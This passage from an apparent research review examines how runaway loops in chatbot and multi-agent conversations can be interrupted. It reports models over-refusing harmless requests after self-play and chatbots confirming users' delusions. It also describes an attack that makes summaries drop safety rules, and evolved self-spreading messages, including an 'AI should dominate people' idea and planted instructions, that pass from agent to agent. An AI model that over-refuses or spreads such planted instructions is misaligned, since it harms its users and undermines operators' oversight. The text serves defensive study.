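| Everything it had written | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens, copied | 74.0% |
| A summary by an untrained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A summary by a trained model, plus the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of progress, plus the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Most of the gain came from cutting the context. The untrained summary was no better than a copy of the most recent text, partly because only about half of these summaries recorded which problems the model had finished, compared with 90% of the trained summaries. Cao and Xie trained the summariser to keep the model's next steps close to what they would have been with the full recent history. This suits arithmetic, but in a runaway loop it would keep the model going in the direction that the summary should interrupt.

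Summaries often lose rules. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 compressed text under an explicit instruction to keep the safety rules. Only 53% of the rules survived the first round, and 10% remained after the fifth. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports slower losses, with about one rule in three missing after the first compaction and two in three after the tenth. No alternative tested was consistently better than the agent's default summary, even when the agent could open a file containing the full earlier context.

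*Beyond Compaction* (2026) observes that nothing in a summary shows what was left out, so an agent may not notice the loss. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this by influencing the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule.

A circuit breaker written as an instruction in the context, such as to stop after 20 exchanges or to consult a person before acting, could disappear in the first summary while the conversation it was meant to limit continues. Operators can avoid this by keeping such rules outside the summarised text and reinserting them each time. They can't easily do the same for instructions that a user typed partway through and that exist nowhere else.

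These measurements cover task performance and rules, not false beliefs or escalating language. A theme that recurs in hundreds of messages seems more likely to survive compaction than a warning that appears once. If so, compaction could remove the reasons for doubt and keep the delusion, which would be worse than either a full reset or no reset.

### What a reset leaves behind

Shnaidman's results on mentioning a wrong answer suggest that, if a product's stored memory survives the reset, the wording of the stored note matters. The note "The user has discovered a new force" would probably do more harm than "The user said they had discovered a new force, which nobody has verified". Deleting the note would be safer than rewording it, but the chatbot would then lose its record that the person might need help.

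A person can also paste an old transcript into a new chat, as one of Moore and colleagues' participants did with a ritual text. The chatbot's earlier replies then become part of the user's message. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the planted mistakes lowered accuracy less when they were in the user's message than when they were presented as the model's own past solution, but the drop was still 27 percentage points.

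The person still holds the belief after a reset, even if they paste nothing from the old conversation. On Mehta and colleagues' average estimates, one delusional message in an otherwise empty conversation raises the chance of a delusional reply to about 21%. That is far below the chance after a long, unbroken run of endorsements, so a reset makes a sensible first reply more likely. The rest of the conversation depends on whether the chatbot gives one.

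When two agents are talking, an operator also has to clear any shared files and message boards that either agent can read. If the operator clears only one agent's context, the other can resume the conversation where it stopped.

*DelusionEval* comes close to testing a cut on real delusional conversations, because it varies how much earlier text GPT-5.4 reads before the last 20 or so messages. Its estimate of the effect of adding earlier messages implies that cutting 350 of them would lower the rate of delusional replies by roughly 14 percentage points. The experiment always keeps the most recent messages, which already contain delusional content, so it approximates a partial cut, not a full reset.

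None of these experiments followed a live partner after the reset. A trial with people could use mild disagreements, randomly assign participants to continue an old chat or start an empty one, and record how confident they are a week later. An equivalent test for agents would need few resources. Researchers could stop a self-play conversation halfway, copy it several times, clear the context of neither agent, one or both, and let each copy continue. If pairs with both contexts cleared returned to the same attractor as quickly as before, resets would only delay the loop.

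## Experiments that add outside evidence or a new instruction

A reset removes text from a conversation. A product can also add text while the conversation continues, such as retrieved facts, a corrective instruction to the model, or the output of a second system that checks the model's replies.

| What the product adds | What triggers it | Where the text enters | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
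| Retrieved facts | The user asks for a search, or the model starts one | In the context before the model replies, and usually in the reply too | Model and person |
| Corrective instruction | Every turn, a set length, or a score from a classifier | In the system prompt (the developer's instructions) or at the end of the user's message | Usually only the model |
| Checking system | Each reply the model drafts | Between the draft and the screen, as a rewrite or a warning | The person, and the model on later turns if the new text stays in the history |

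Unlike the other additions, a rewritten reply can replace the original in the conversation history, so that the model's later turns build on the new version. This matters because the chatbot's own earlier messages did most to sustain the delusions that Mehta and colleagues studied.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The best evidence that facts from a chatbot can weaken a firmly held belief comes from randomised trials on conspiracy theories. The best known is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In it, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo read the description and argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model.

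Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A person who started at 80 on the 100-point scale would end at about 64, so the typical participant still believed the theory, but less strongly. About a quarter of participants dropped below the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

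Two trials from 2025 tested what makes these conversations work. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions, and the effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade without facts or evidence. A team led by Esther Boissin told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well for them as for the others, so trust in AI doesn't seem to be necessary.

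The same format can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, people discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants rated the model more favourably when it promoted the theory. A later corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a theory, which fits the formal result that a sycophantic chatbot misleads people less often if it is truthful than if it invents evidence.

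Short fact-checks have done worse than conversations. In the 2024 trial *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did help. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

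A chatbot in a delusional spiral will often be unsure in this way, because nobody has published a rebuttal of the person's private theory. A reply such as "I can't find evidence against this" may sound like support for the theory.

### Why someone in a spiral is harder to reach

The model in the conspiracy trials had no earlier conversations with the participants, had not endorsed their beliefs, and was instructed to argue against them. That is closer to Allan Brooks taking his theory to a second chatbot than to a person asking the original chatbot for sources.

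The beliefs also differ. Conspiracy theories usually concern public events, so a model can draw on public evidence. Among the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient. A physicist can check a claim about faster-than-light travel, but when the delusion is that the chatbot is conscious, the main evidence is what the chatbot says about itself. If it suddenly denies being conscious, the user may take that as proof that the company has silenced it.

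The chatbot may also explain the evidence away. *DelusionEval* includes conversation histories chosen because the chatbot had dismissed counterevidence, and reports that 22.4% of the original replies in them did so at the strict cutoff. When the researchers replayed the histories, the figure was 13.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.7% for GPT-4o and 0.2% for GPT-5.4. A search tool would be less useful attached to Gemini 2.5 Pro than to GPT-5.4.

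*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises clinical guidance, which is to acknowledge the person's distress without agreeing with the belief, and to question the belief only cautiously, because confrontation can make the person defensive and damage trust. Three rounds of rebuttal go against this advice. The conspiracy trials show that facts can work on confident people, but the 20% reduction in belief may not carry over to someone who has spent weeks building a theory with the chatbot that now disputes it.

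Facts can still help the model even if the person rejects them, as the trusted evidence did in Shnaidman's tests.

### Scoring the user's language at every turn

An instruction can be added even when no one knows the right answer. *AI Psychosis* tested a very short one. A classifier scored the user's latest message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language, and the program put the score in the chatbot's prompt with the words "Respond to the following message accordingly." The prompt didn't define the scale or the word "accordingly."

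The researchers simulated the users by having GPT-5-nano imitate 1,166 people who often posted in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal. The model based each imitation on five of the person's posts. Every conversation ran for 34 turns. The table shows the average change in the user's score per turn.

| Chatbot | Without the score in its prompt | With the score in its prompt |
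|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 |

One simulated user claimed that a site's moderators were secretly talking about him and had changed the site because of his post. Without the score, the chatbot called this alarming and asked what other patterns suggested they were watching him. With the score, it said it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation works, help with an appeal or find support.

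The intervention changed the loop itself, because the conversation continued and its direction reversed. The pattern held for conversations of 20 and 50 turns. Two annotators also read 100 conversations and judged whether the delusional language was decreasing. Their labels matched whether the intervention was present 88% of the time.

The score itself may not have caused the improvement, however. The ordinary prompt never mentioned delusions, and the researchers did not compare the real score with a random one or with a fixed sentence about delusions, so the word "delusion" alone might have been enough. The measure could also exaggerate the benefit. The researchers trained the classifier to separate posts in those forums from posts about subjects such as cooking and engineering, so a chatbot that changes the subject to appeal procedures will lower the score whether or not the user's belief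 has weakened.

The instruction was also present from the first turn, so the chatbot never had to abandon a long run of earlier endorsements. In Shnaidman's tests, requests to ignore the history usually failed once such a run had built up. The result therefore supports using such a prompt early but provides little evidence about adding one in week three.

### Which instruction works

Aquilina and colleagues compared several kinds of preparation. They based 30 fictional personas on 40 reported cases and gave each persona delusions about a sentient AI, an emotional bond with an AI, or a spiritual mission. Qwen3.6-27B played each persona for 16 turns, moving from casual talk to self-harm or an intent to hurt someone. In a matched version, the same persona was equally distressed but had no delusion.

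Without any intervention, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. When asked to assess the last four turns, every model rated at least 88% of the delusional turns as moderately distressed. Yet OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards help in only 8.3% of its replies in those turns, compared with 37.2% when there was no delusion.

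The researchers then tested seven additions on the four open models. For most of the additions, the model first wrote an assessment, a recommendation or a summary in a separate step, and the program inserted that text into the system prompt for the reply. An odds ratio below 1 means the behaviour became less likely. The middle column gives the additional effect in delusional conversations.

| Text inserted before the reply | Confirms the delusion | Directs the user to help |
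|---|---|---|
| Assessment of distress | No clear effect | 1.88 |
| Assessment of distress, with advice on replying | No clear effect | 1.71 |
| Assessment of delusion | 0.68 (could be chance) | No clear effect |
| Assessment of delusion, with advice on replying | 0.40 | 1.91 |
| Advice on replying alone | No clear effect | 0.81 (could be chance) |
| Summary of the conversation | Somewhat worse | 0.61 |
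| Fixed safety instruction | 0.60 (could be chance) | 1.71 |

Only an assessment of delusion combined with advice clearly reduced confirmation of delusions. Assessing distress reduced replies that enabled harm, with an odds ratio of 0.36, but had almost no effect in delusional conversations, where an interaction of 2.69 brought the odds ratio to about 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69). In those conversations, the chatbot recognized that the person was suffering but offered help that treated the delusion as true.

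The summary probably did harm because it made the model restate the delusion just before replying. That is a warning for compaction.

The best method relies on the model detecting delusions, and some models were bad at this. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns in which the user was distressed but not delusional. An operator could use a more capable model to detect delusions, but Aquilina and colleagues did not test that.

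Their simulated user reacted to each reply, so conversations under different instructions diverged. The researchers list this as a limitation because it mixes an instruction's effect on one reply with its effect on everything that follows. This is partly an advantage for judging a circuit breaker, since the combined effect matters in use.

Their analysis also helps identify which part of sycophancy an instruction should target. In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive. Emotional validation was associated with fewer such attempts in both settings. Aquilina and colleagues propose that each unchallenged premise makes the next one harder to challenge, though a correlation can't establish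 this.

### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

In 2025, users noticed that Anthropic was adding a reminder to long conversations with Claude. According to the copies they published, Claude should not open with praise, use emojis unless the person asks for them, or support self-destructive behaviour, and it should raise its concerns openly if it notices signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality. According to Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post about AI companions, the system silently adds the text to the end of the user's message once the conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags something.

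That position probably gives the text a strong effect, because the latest message mattered a lot in Lu and colleagues' measurements. Repeating the text also keeps it from being lost in a summary.

The drawback is that a long conversation usually isn't a sign of trouble, and a novelist reaches the threshold at the same point as a person with a delusion. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that the reminder abruptly turned Claude from a collaborator into a critic, and that users could see the change happen. He wants such mechanisms hidden from users. But hiding the reminder better would not remove the change in tone, and would leave people with no way to explain it.

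Anthropic kept the reminder, and in its published instructions for later Claude models it describes the reminder as a way to help Claude remember its instructions. It tells Claude to continue normally if the reminder isn't relevant. Codependent AI reports a new wave of complaints in 2026, after Anthropic updated its policy on safety warnings.

Users also reported that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. Noqta (2026), a technology site, describes such advice at 8:30 in the morning and blames it partly on the reminder. The site also quotes an Anthropic employee who called the habit "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. According to the headline of Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026), nobody, including Anthropic, seems to fully understand the cause, so the link to the reminder is unproven.

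These accounts show that the reminder annoyed people. They don't measure whether it weakened a delusion, and the people most likely to complain are those who didn't need it. A better design would respond to the conversation's content, like the instructions triggered by drift in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*.

### Rewriting one reply in the middle of a conversation

The rewriting experiment in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) started after a conversation had already gone wrong, unlike the tests that used prompts from the first turn. The paper's audit system, SIM-VAIL, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and mania, and try to provoke unsafe replies for up to ten turns. The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots and had a model score each reply from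 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

They found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7, then made two copies of the conversation up to that point:

1. One copy kept the reply. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced it with a safer version.
2. The simulated user read whichever version its copy contained and wrote a new message.
3. The original chatbot answered, without further help, and the conversation continued for five exchanges.

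The chatbot's next reply was safer in the rewritten copy. Over the five exchanges, the estimated difference was 0.41 points, with no clear sign of fading. We would expect a single edit to have a lasting effect if a chatbot builds on its own earlier replies. But 0.41 points is small on a scale where the trigger was 7. The rest of the history was unchanged, and the simulated user still had instructions to provoke a failure.

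In a companion experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply. Judging by the reported test statistics, this effect was about four times as large, relative to its variation, as the effect in the other experiment. It also acted on the very next reply, so it didn't have to last as long. A product can't change what a person types, so it has to use the weaker method and probably has to repeat the edit.

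Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that products could score each reply and edit risky ones before the user sees them. Their experiment doesn't show how often such a system would interfere needlessly, because they selected the replies from finished conversations. The scores are also imprecise. Individual clinicians' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with each other's at only 0.41.

In one of the four patterns the researchers identified, concerning replies appeared soon after the first turn and continued. A reminder sent only after a conversation had become long would come too late for these users.

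### A supervisor and its false alarms

In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms from a supervisor called SHIELD, a language model with a special prompt. SHIELD reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, then either approves the reply or writes a warning for the user. It looks for five problems, including emotional over-attachment, manipulation to prolong the conversation, and encouragement to withdraw from other people, but it does not look for delusion.

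The researchers sent 100 invented prompts to five chatbots. A psychotherapist on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable replies (12.9%) inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64, along with 22 appropriate replies.

Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as a reduction in concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. The second figure is the 26 missed replies as a share of the total. Calling this a reduction assumes that a warning cancels the reply it accompanies, but no user read the warnings, and every test consisted of one message and one reply. The study shows that a supervisor can notice some unhealthy replies, but it does not show that having a supervisor changes how a conversation turns out.

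Llama Guard 4, a safety classification model, caught none of the inappropriate replies when used as the supervisor. A supervisor prompt that only named the five problems raised fewer false alarms than the most detailed prompt but left more failures undetected (9.0% of replies, compared with 5.2%).

In the test, 63% of SHIELD's flags were correct. The researchers wrote many of their prompts to provoke bad replies, so this share would be much lower in real use, where bad replies are less common. The table shows the share of correct flags at different rates of bad replies, assuming SHIELD's accuracy stays the same.

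| Share of replies that are inappropriate | Correct flags per 10,000 replies | False alarms per 10,000 replies | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% (the test) | 766 | 444 | 63% |
| 1% | 59 | 505 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 509 | 1% |

Someone who receives 20 harmless replies would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one warning, if the errors are independent. Ordinary small talk is probably easier to classify than these prompts, so the true figure may be lower. Still, people would learn to ignore warnings that appeared this often.

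A runaway loop gives the supervisor more chances to catch a bad reply. At the same accuracy, the supervisor would catch at least one of three bad replies 93% of the time. It could therefore wait for several flags before acting, and accept that the first few bad replies get through. A mistaken quiet rewrite also does less harm than a mistaken visible warning, because making a harmless reply slightly more cautious barely affects the user. This favours rewriting early on weak evidence and reserving warnings for repeated flags, though none of these studies compared the two.

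### What carries over to agents

None of these experiments gave live search to two agents that were driving each other to escalate. Search would probably help if the agents were inflating a claim that a document or a test could settle. It would do little to stop the exchange of thanks between two copies of Claude Opus 4, because that exchange contains no claim that a search could refute. Each agent might also search only for evidence that supports what the other says, as a sycophantic chatbot does for a person.

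Instructions and supervisors should transfer more easily, because they respond to the direction of a conversation and can work even when the truth is unknown. An operator also has more control over agents than over a person, since a program can inspect and rewrite both agents' messages before delivering them. When a person is in the conversation, the program can edit only the chatbot's side, and halving that side's response was not enough to stop the loop in the two-equation example.

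## Experiments with agents left to talk to each other

Several research groups have let agents talk to each other without interference. Their results are a baseline for judging measures that interrupt such conversations.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Late messages often contained Sanskrit, rows of emojis or blank space representing silence.

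Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each show that the subject varied much less than the style. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of them, but one conversation contained it 2,725 times. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way, and its researchers saw no other attractor as strong.

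### Where other models end up

Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from several companies. They told each copy in its prompt that it was an AI agent talking to another one and could explore any topic. The first message was "Hello!", and each conversation ran for 60 messages. A judge model classified each transcript into one of six phases. The last two count as the spiritual state.

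Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those last two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Models from several companies therefore reach the attractor, but not all of Anthropic's do.

A model can avoid the spiritual state and still get stuck. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 4.3 followed a court case about a flood through hearings, appeals and sanctions, and message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The judge model put this conversation in the first and mildest phase because the scale measures only progress towards spiritual language, so an operator who watched only for that known attractor would have missed the loop.

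Ko and Geiping describe other ways their debates ended. Gemini and GPT-4o mini fell into loops of mutual validation, and Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, ended up expressing its certainty in repeated slogans. GPT-4.1 nano settled into a fixed template for paraphrasing its partner. Claude Haiku, which tends to qualify its claims, ended up questioning the conversation itself. These descriptions rest on seven selected conversations, but they suggest that self-play exaggerates a model's existing habits. They also show that giving models a topic to debate isn't enough to prevent this.

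Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers more recent Claude models. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of third-party notes on that card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model. The table shows the most common main topic for five of these models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
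| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is much lower than the 90% to 100% in the 2025 card, but the two were measured differently. The earlier figure includes every conversation that explored consciousness or the models' own existence, while this one is based only on each conversation's main topic. The opening instructions also differed.

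*Section 7*, from the same notes, adds that 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent "meta-loops" rather than in spiritual language or emojis. The newer model's conversations stay readable for longer, but many still loop. A change in how conversations end is therefore weak evidence that a developer has weakened the loop.

### Whether the spiritual state does harm

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how a finished conversation affects a model's later behaviour. They left the whole transcript in the context and then sent the model harmful requests. Every model that had room to improve gave safe answers more often than before, and the increase was larger after conversations that had reached the spiritual state.

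The researchers are cautious about crediting that state, because the conversations that reached it came mostly from different models than those that didn't. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. On this evidence, the drift mainly causes lost work rather than more dangerous answers.

The transcript can still change what a model is willing to do. With its own 60-message conversation in context, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer all 42 questions in a survey about its worldview, and in one refusal it cited what the conversation had established. Without the conversation, it answered all 42, so a context reset removed the effect completely.

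### A task, a role or a different first message

Researchers have tried several changes that might keep agents out of the spiritual state:

| Change | Model | Conversations that reached the spiritual state |
|---|---|---|
| A set task or role, with an automated auditor as the partner | Claude Opus 4 | About 13% within 50 turns |
| An arithmetic problem as the first message, instead of "Hello!" | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 of 3 |
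| A prompt that makes each copy a tax accountant | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 of 1 |
| A prompt that makes each copy an accountant who helps clients evade taxes | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 of 1 |
| No change | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 of 5 |

In the arithmetic runs, the system prompt still offered complete freedom. Only the first message differed, and it affected the next 59. If the opening made no difference, the chance of all three runs without the spiritual state falling in the arithmetic group would be 1 in 56. But three runs are too few to estimate how often conversations with this opening reach that state. Even if 60% did, three runs would all avoid it about 6% of the time.

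The 13% figure comes from audits in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. In one audit, Claude Opus 4 began by planning a hidden criminal network and ended with words from Zen Buddhism. The model drifted away from a harmful task as well as useful ones. The audits changed both the task and the conversation partner, so the low rate doesn't show how much the task alone contributed.

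None of these conversations lasted long enough to show whether a task prevents the state or only delays it. Suppose a task leaves the same small chance of entering the state at every turn. A 13% rate over 50 turns then means about 0.28% per turn, and about 75% of conversations would enter the state within 500 turns. An agent that works for days could easily run longer than that. But fewer conversations may enter the state if the task keeps supplying new material, such as test results or customer orders, because each input moves the conversation away from the agents' own words.

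A first message affects later turns only through the replies that build on it. Once the agents finish the arithmetic, nothing obvious keeps them from turning their attention to each other. A role in the system prompt stays in the context throughout, so its effect may last longer, but one run of each role is too few to confirm this.

Giving Claude Opus 4 the option to leave also kept it out of the spiritual state, because it ended the conversations after about seven turns.

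### What a human turn can do

An agent can drift without a partner. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave each agent a memory and told it that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The agent's final response in each cycle became its input for the next. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

The runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it and looked for errors in its own code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, and in the other seven it built philosophical theories about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Agents without a task therefore do not always drift, and the choice of model can matter more than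 any later interruption.

The agents could also write to a human operator, who replied only when asked. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about its purpose and its environment. The operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent has freedom, and explained the difference between the agent's hardware and the information it works with. The agent stored these answers and built them into a theory of itself. Human replies can reinforce the loop when they accept a drifting agent's framing.

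A fairer test of interruption would be for a person to ask the agents to do something practical. Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this might return a drifting agent to its usual behavior at once, but the earlier conversation would still be in the agent's context after the person left.

Szeider's system also automatically compared the meaning of an agent's reflections from different cycles and warned the agent when they became too similar. The warning rarely appeared over ten cycles, even though several agents wrote about their own nature throughout. An agent can apparently stay on one theme and vary its wording enough to do so without triggering the warning.

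### Repetition is a different failure

A program can detect a mechanical loop, where the same words or actions repeat, much more easily than semantic drift, where each message is new but the conversation keeps moving in one direction.

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) paired two models with no system prompt and started them with a single sentence. Many conversations became repetitive and stayed that way, since each model received repetitive text and produced more of it. The researchers limited replies to 50 tokens, which often cut sentences short and may have contributed to the repetition. They proposed outside intervention as a next step but did not test it.

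Drift can also end in repetition. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite finished one conversation by sending each other only the word "Presence". Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that ordinary farewells have similar features, such as short messages and repeated words. A detector that looked only at repetition would mistake these farewells for a runaway loop. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore counted a conversation as reaching the final phase only if it had already spent some time in the later phases.

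Developers can train models to avoid repetition. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with a reward for avoiding repetition simulated two colleagues, who planned a team event within 12 turns. Without that reward in training, the model had the colleagues exchange the same pair of thank-you messages from turn 14 to turn 19. The reward apparently prevented the loop, so the conversation needed no cap to stop it. One pair of dialogues can't show how reliably this works.

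Blocking repetition while the model runs has a weaker effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied a small model that tended to repeat a tool call, such as a search or a command, just after seeing it fail. Preventing the model from generating an exact repeat cut the repetition rate from 31% to 8% and the share of runs with loops from 29% to 12%. But the model completed no more tasks than before, so fewer loops don't prove that an agent has recovered. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the program expected a tool call, which a ban on repeats doesn't prevent. A different change raised task success by 17 percentage points without reducing repetition.

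An exact-match detector misses a repeated request if the agent rewords it. The remaining repeats in this experiment were exact, but such a detector would miss GPT-4.1 nano's paraphrases in Ko and Geiping's debates.

### How a loop escapes its limit

The main software frameworks for building agents offer turn caps, but developers can omit or misplace them. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public agent projects for loops with no reliable way to stop.

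Their tool reads the code without running it. It traces every path by which an agent's output can lead back to another model call, then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. The tool reported 74 problems, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. These included:

- 17 cases in which the program kept retrying after an error
- 16 in which a model could keep calling tools
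- 14 in which agents could keep talking to each other with no limit on turns

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, because the tool can miss cases and the researchers excluded conversations that merely make no progress. However, the study shows only that these programs could run without end, not that they did.

In one project, an assistant from Nvidia's published examples, the program calls a model and checks whether the reply contains any text or a tool call. If the reply is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one makes the history longer. Only the model's output can end the loop. Hou and colleagues found this dependence on the model in 26 of the 68 cases. It is a poor safeguard against a runaway conversation because the agents' judgement about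 when to stop may be what has failed.

A message limit can also fail to stop a runaway conversation if it resets each time the conversation restarts. Suppose two agents may exchange up to ten messages, and a third program checks their answer and sends them back if it finds a fault. The agents stop after ten messages each time, but the checker can restart them indefinitely. A second limit of five attempts would cap the total at 50 messages.

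A turn limit counts every turn equally, but later turns use more tokens because the model rereads the whole history. If each message adds 500 tokens, the models read about 2.5 million tokens in total over a conversation of 100 messages and about 250 million over one of 1,000. A budget for tokens or money therefore stops a long conversation earlier than a generous turn limit would. A time limit also stops a program that is waiting for a reply that never comes.

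All these limits only restrict how long a run lasts, so the loop continues if an operator resumes the run. They still protect the operator from an unlimited bill, which matters because 65 of the 68 failures could run up large charges and tie up the model.

### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

With more than two agents, a conversation that ends between two of them can continue with others. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They had a language model write such ideas, test them on agents and improve the most successful ones over many rounds. The results therefore show what can spread, but not how often such spread happens spontaneously.

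In the first set of experiments, six agents shared a programming project for 30 turns each. One agent received the idea in its system prompt and could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end of the experiment.

A love of whales spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted an idea when the first agent to hold it could message only one teammate, because that teammate then had to pass it on. Operators can therefore set up a circuit breaker before any conversation begins by restricting which agents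 can message each other.

The second set of experiments tested whether context resets stop the spread. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, keeping only their files. One of those files, which the agent could edit, became part of its system prompt at the start of the next session. The researchers spread instructions to carry out an action, such as creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency.

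An agent with the instructions in that special file infected its next partner 55% of the time. When the instructions were saved in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never raised the subject. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an idea that passes on with probability p at each meeting tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others. That takes two meetings per agent at 55% and six at 17%.

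A context reset fails if the agent can write its own future instructions. Operators can lock the file that holds those instructions or restore it when they reset the context. They would also have to clean most of the infected agents at once, because any that remain can infect the others again.

Broader beliefs often became milder as agents retold them. A message about the rights of AI systems became a general promise to treat other minds as real, and one about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer and operating system. Retelling apparently can weaken an idea, which is the opposite of what happens in a runaway loop. The most durable messages included instructions for each agent to copy them word for word, which prevented this weakening.

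### Warnings, tasks and distrust

The most effective defence was a paragraph in the agent's standing instructions that warned of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Agents with this warning were immune in the main comparison. The researchers then tried and failed to evolve messages that would get past it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the idea from its files.

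This weakens the agents' influence on each other without ending the conversation. The agents read the warning before they met anyone, so its success is consistent with Shnaidman's tests, in which late instructions failed. The partners that recovered are a more hopeful sign, because they had already adopted the idea. They recovered while talking with an agent that had not adopted it, so adding a third party may work when it is too late for an instruction.

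Giving agents programming tasks also reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and didn't mention the idea. The idea could still be in an agent's files at the next session, so the tasks may only delay the spread. Agents with no defined role or personality were the most susceptible.

The researchers also told some agents that they were on a social network, and these agents trusted the messages less. Susceptibility also varied by model, but more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instructions even when they were in its own file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

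Many of the evolved messages used the language of consciousness, resonance and persistence, much like the conversations between copies of Claude. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that language models add these themes when asked to write a self-spreading idea, even before any selection for success. The themes helped ideas spread somewhat but were not necessary. A filter for mystical language would therefore miss some spreading ideas and stop some harmless conversations.

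### Agents in real use

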